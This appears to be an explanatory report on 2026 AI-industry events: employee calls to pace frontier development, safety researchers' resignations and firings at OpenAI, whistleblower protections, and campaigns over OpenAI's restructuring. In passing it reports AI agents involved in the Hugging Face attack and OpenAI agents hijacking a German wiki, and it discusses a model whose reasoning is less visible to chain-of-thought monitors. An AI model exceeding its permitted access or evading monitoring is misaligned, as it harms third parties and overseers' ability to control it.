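On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI developers published Pacing the Frontier (2026), a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers feared that AI systems able to do AI research might gain abilities faster than anyone could learn to control them.

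One copy of the statement has 1,171 signatories, and Jasmine Wang of OpenAI later counted 1,386. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that she guessed this was 8% to 10% of everyone employed by the leading developers. Wang and two colleagues later wrote in a letter that 394 of the signatures came from OpenAI employees.

The statement put little direct pressure on employers because it contained no demands on them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement calls for the ability to slow down, not an actual pause, and that the signers disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.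 OpenAI officially replied that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

In early September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI developers of gambling with people's lives. His post on X had over 115 million views within days. He had left after four months, two months before any of his shares vested, and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to do so.

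Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Joe Benton, a former manager on Anthropic's safety team, then explained why he had left two weeks earlier. He argued that a developer could lose control of its systems without the public finding out, and called for companies to disclose safety incidents and near misses (Hindustan Times, *'We may not survive this': another Anthropic employee quits*).

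Coxon's resignation encouraged other employees to speak up. Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that workers at the leading developers urged executives to pause until they had proper safeguards. Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both worried that agreeing with each other to pause might violate antitrust law.

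The companies made several commitments soon afterward. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators continuing access. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", including office space and internal tools. Anthropic's employees are supposed to share information with them, except on topics such as model design. OpenAI ran a trial with METR and Redwood Research, though METR said the company redacted some of the findings it could share. None of these commitments concerned executive pay or board seats.

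It is hard to say how much of this the employees caused. The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed regulators and the public, and both companies were preparing to sell shares. METR's report on the attack also influenced Coxon, who resigned days after it came out. Amodei had signed the July statement, so he already accepted that pacing might be necessary. But his essay appeared within days of Coxon's post, while his staff were pressing for a pause. Pressure from employees probably affected when he acted more than it changed his views.

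### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around the end of September 2026. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry. Wang managed a safety program and had coined the term "pacing".

The dispute began after 1 September, when the news site The Information reported, based on a leak, that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more capable but its reasoning less visible. Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read these steps to catch models planning to misbehave, and OpenAI's researchers used them to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. Korbak and Balesni had argued for months against designs that would make the chain of thought less informative.

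OpenAI's chief scientist called the article confused, and the company began looking for its source. Security staff suspected Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on METR's investigation, and asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the employees had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

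OpenAI said the three employees it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the employees had acknowledged. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It has not published details, and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

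In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the leak and wrote that all their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. By their account, Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing a proposal and kept his managers informed. Korbak said OpenAI gave him only a spoken explanation, which was that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way. He believes he was really fired for his warnings about monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

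Wang said OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting and, she said, failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself.

Neither side has proved its case. Disappearing messages are a common security precaution, but they destroy evidence that could have cleared the researchers or confirmed OpenAI's suspicions. OpenAI's silence about the details may protect the researchers' privacy as well as its own secrets. However, OpenAI says it fired the researchers for breaking clear rules, while they say it never told them in writing what they had done. The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, whose members could compare the evidence with the stated grounds without publishing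 either.

The researchers' main fear was that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November it announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR. The effect on other employees is harder to judge, because the main evidence so far is Korbak's statement that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. The 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and gave him until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions.

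xAI faces a similar accusation. A former engineer says the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok's safety and bias (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). He has sued in a California court, which would give him access to evidence that OpenAI's former employees don't have.

### What whistleblower laws protect

California law protects employees who report wrongdoing to the government or inside their company, but generally not those who go to the press or a private organization. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI made this point about the OpenAI dismissals (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He knew of no law protecting disclosures to an outside safety group, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. A company with valuable secrets can't reasonably let each employee decide which outsiders to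 trust. But a safety group such as METR may understand a warning about an AI model far better than a government office would.

California's general whistleblower law protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a law or regulation. Much dangerous AI research is legal, so the state's SB 53 also protects employees who report that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

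These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who learns of a dangerous test while working on something else would have to rely on the general law.

If Korbak and Balesni sued, their conversations with METR and Greenblatt would help them less than their warnings inside OpenAI. They would have to show that those warnings concerned a catastrophic risk and contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI would have difficulty proving this without disclosing what it says they did.

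SB 53 could also help bad news reach a board. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for safety reports, send monthly updates to the person who made each report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Executives accused of wrongdoing don't receive the reports about them. The two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring could have used this channel to reach the directors. A quarterly summary could still arrive too late, as the Hugging Face attack came only two weeks after the port sweep of 27 June.

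Under federal securities law, the SEC bars companies from stopping employees who want to contact it, and pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company had made staff sign agreements giving up these payments. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make whistleblower disclosures. The SEC can usually act only if a company misled investors, so an employee would need to connect the dangerous test to something the company told investors.

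### Customers, polls and press coverage

Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* mentions an AP-NORC poll in which most Americans said AI is developing too fast. Polls like this can encourage politicians to act, but they don't threaten a developer's income. Scripps News also reported that most Americans use AI but few are willing to pay for it, and users who don't pay can't put pressure on a developer by cancelling a subscription.

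The clearest measured reaction by ChatGPT's users was to a military contract, not a safety incident. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon, hours after the government cut off Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use. Campaigners urged people to delete ChatGPT. The number of Americans uninstalling the app nearly quadrupled in a day, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, and Anthropic's Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the US. But a one-day jump in uninstalls is weak evidence of how many people stayed away, and OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors the following month.

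Nobody has published a comparable figure for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn, but competition and weaker demand could explain that just as well as distrust could. Companies that buy access to AI models spend far more than individuals and can often switch developers easily. Kamiya and colleagues found that sales growth slowed at large companies and retailers after hackers took customers' financial information, which suggests that some customers leave after cyberattacks. Nobody has similarly measured how an incident affects a developer's ability to hire.

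A boycott can succeed without reducing sales much. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, Brayden King (2008) examined boycotts of US companies between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to give in when the boycott attracted a lot of media attention and their reputation or sales were already declining. This suggests that a campaign against an AI developer would be most effective soon after an incident, while journalists were still covering it.

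Reporters and independent researchers can also force a company to admit to an incident. Nolan reports that OpenAI knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site but disclosed this only after outside researchers had. Such publicity carries risks for people inside the company. The article about Astra drew attention to a serious safety question, and the search for its source ended with the dismissal of three people who had been raising that question internally.

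After the dismissals, Common Dreams reported that campaigners were calling for protections for employees who speak out. The same week, Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced a bill that would require every AI company operating in the US to obtain a public charter. If Congress passed the bill, the government could use a charter to set conditions on a developer's governance that its founders couldn't vote down.

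### How campaigners changed OpenAI's restructuring

Campaigners had much more success when they asked officials with legal power over OpenAI to use that power. In January 2024, the consumer group Public Citizen began urging California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's charitable status. That December, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business, which gave critics a specific decision to oppose.

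In the spring of 2025, dozens of California charities and labor groups asked the state's attorney general to protect the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. In April, the Not For Private Gain coalition wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its signers included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, law professors and former OpenAI employees. They argued that the nonprofit existed to keep the development of advanced AI safe, so no amount of money could make up for losing control of the company. Twelve former employees made a similar argument in a brief filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

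On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said the board had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Campaigners then pressed for details, since the nonprofit could have formal control of the company without using it. In September, the attorneys general also made a demand about safety after reports linked ChatGPT to the deaths of several users. The October 2025 agreements put the nonprofit's powers in writing.

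Taylor's explanation is good but not conclusive evidence that the campaign mattered, because Musk was suing to stop the restructuring and a company would rather credit civic leaders than a competitor. The attorneys general also had unusual leverage, since a long court fight with either state could have made OpenAI miss SoftBank's deadline and lose $20 billion of investment. The campaigners had no such leverage, but they gave the attorneys general legal arguments for using it and evidence that the public would support them.

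OpenAI still got much of what it wanted, including the end of the cap on investors' profits. It also made opposition harder. During the Musk lawsuit, its lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized the restructuring, demanding their communications and information about their funding. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing them. The groups denied that he was and called the demands intimidation. One of them, Encode, later helped organize the July 2026 statement that OpenAI's chief scientist signed.
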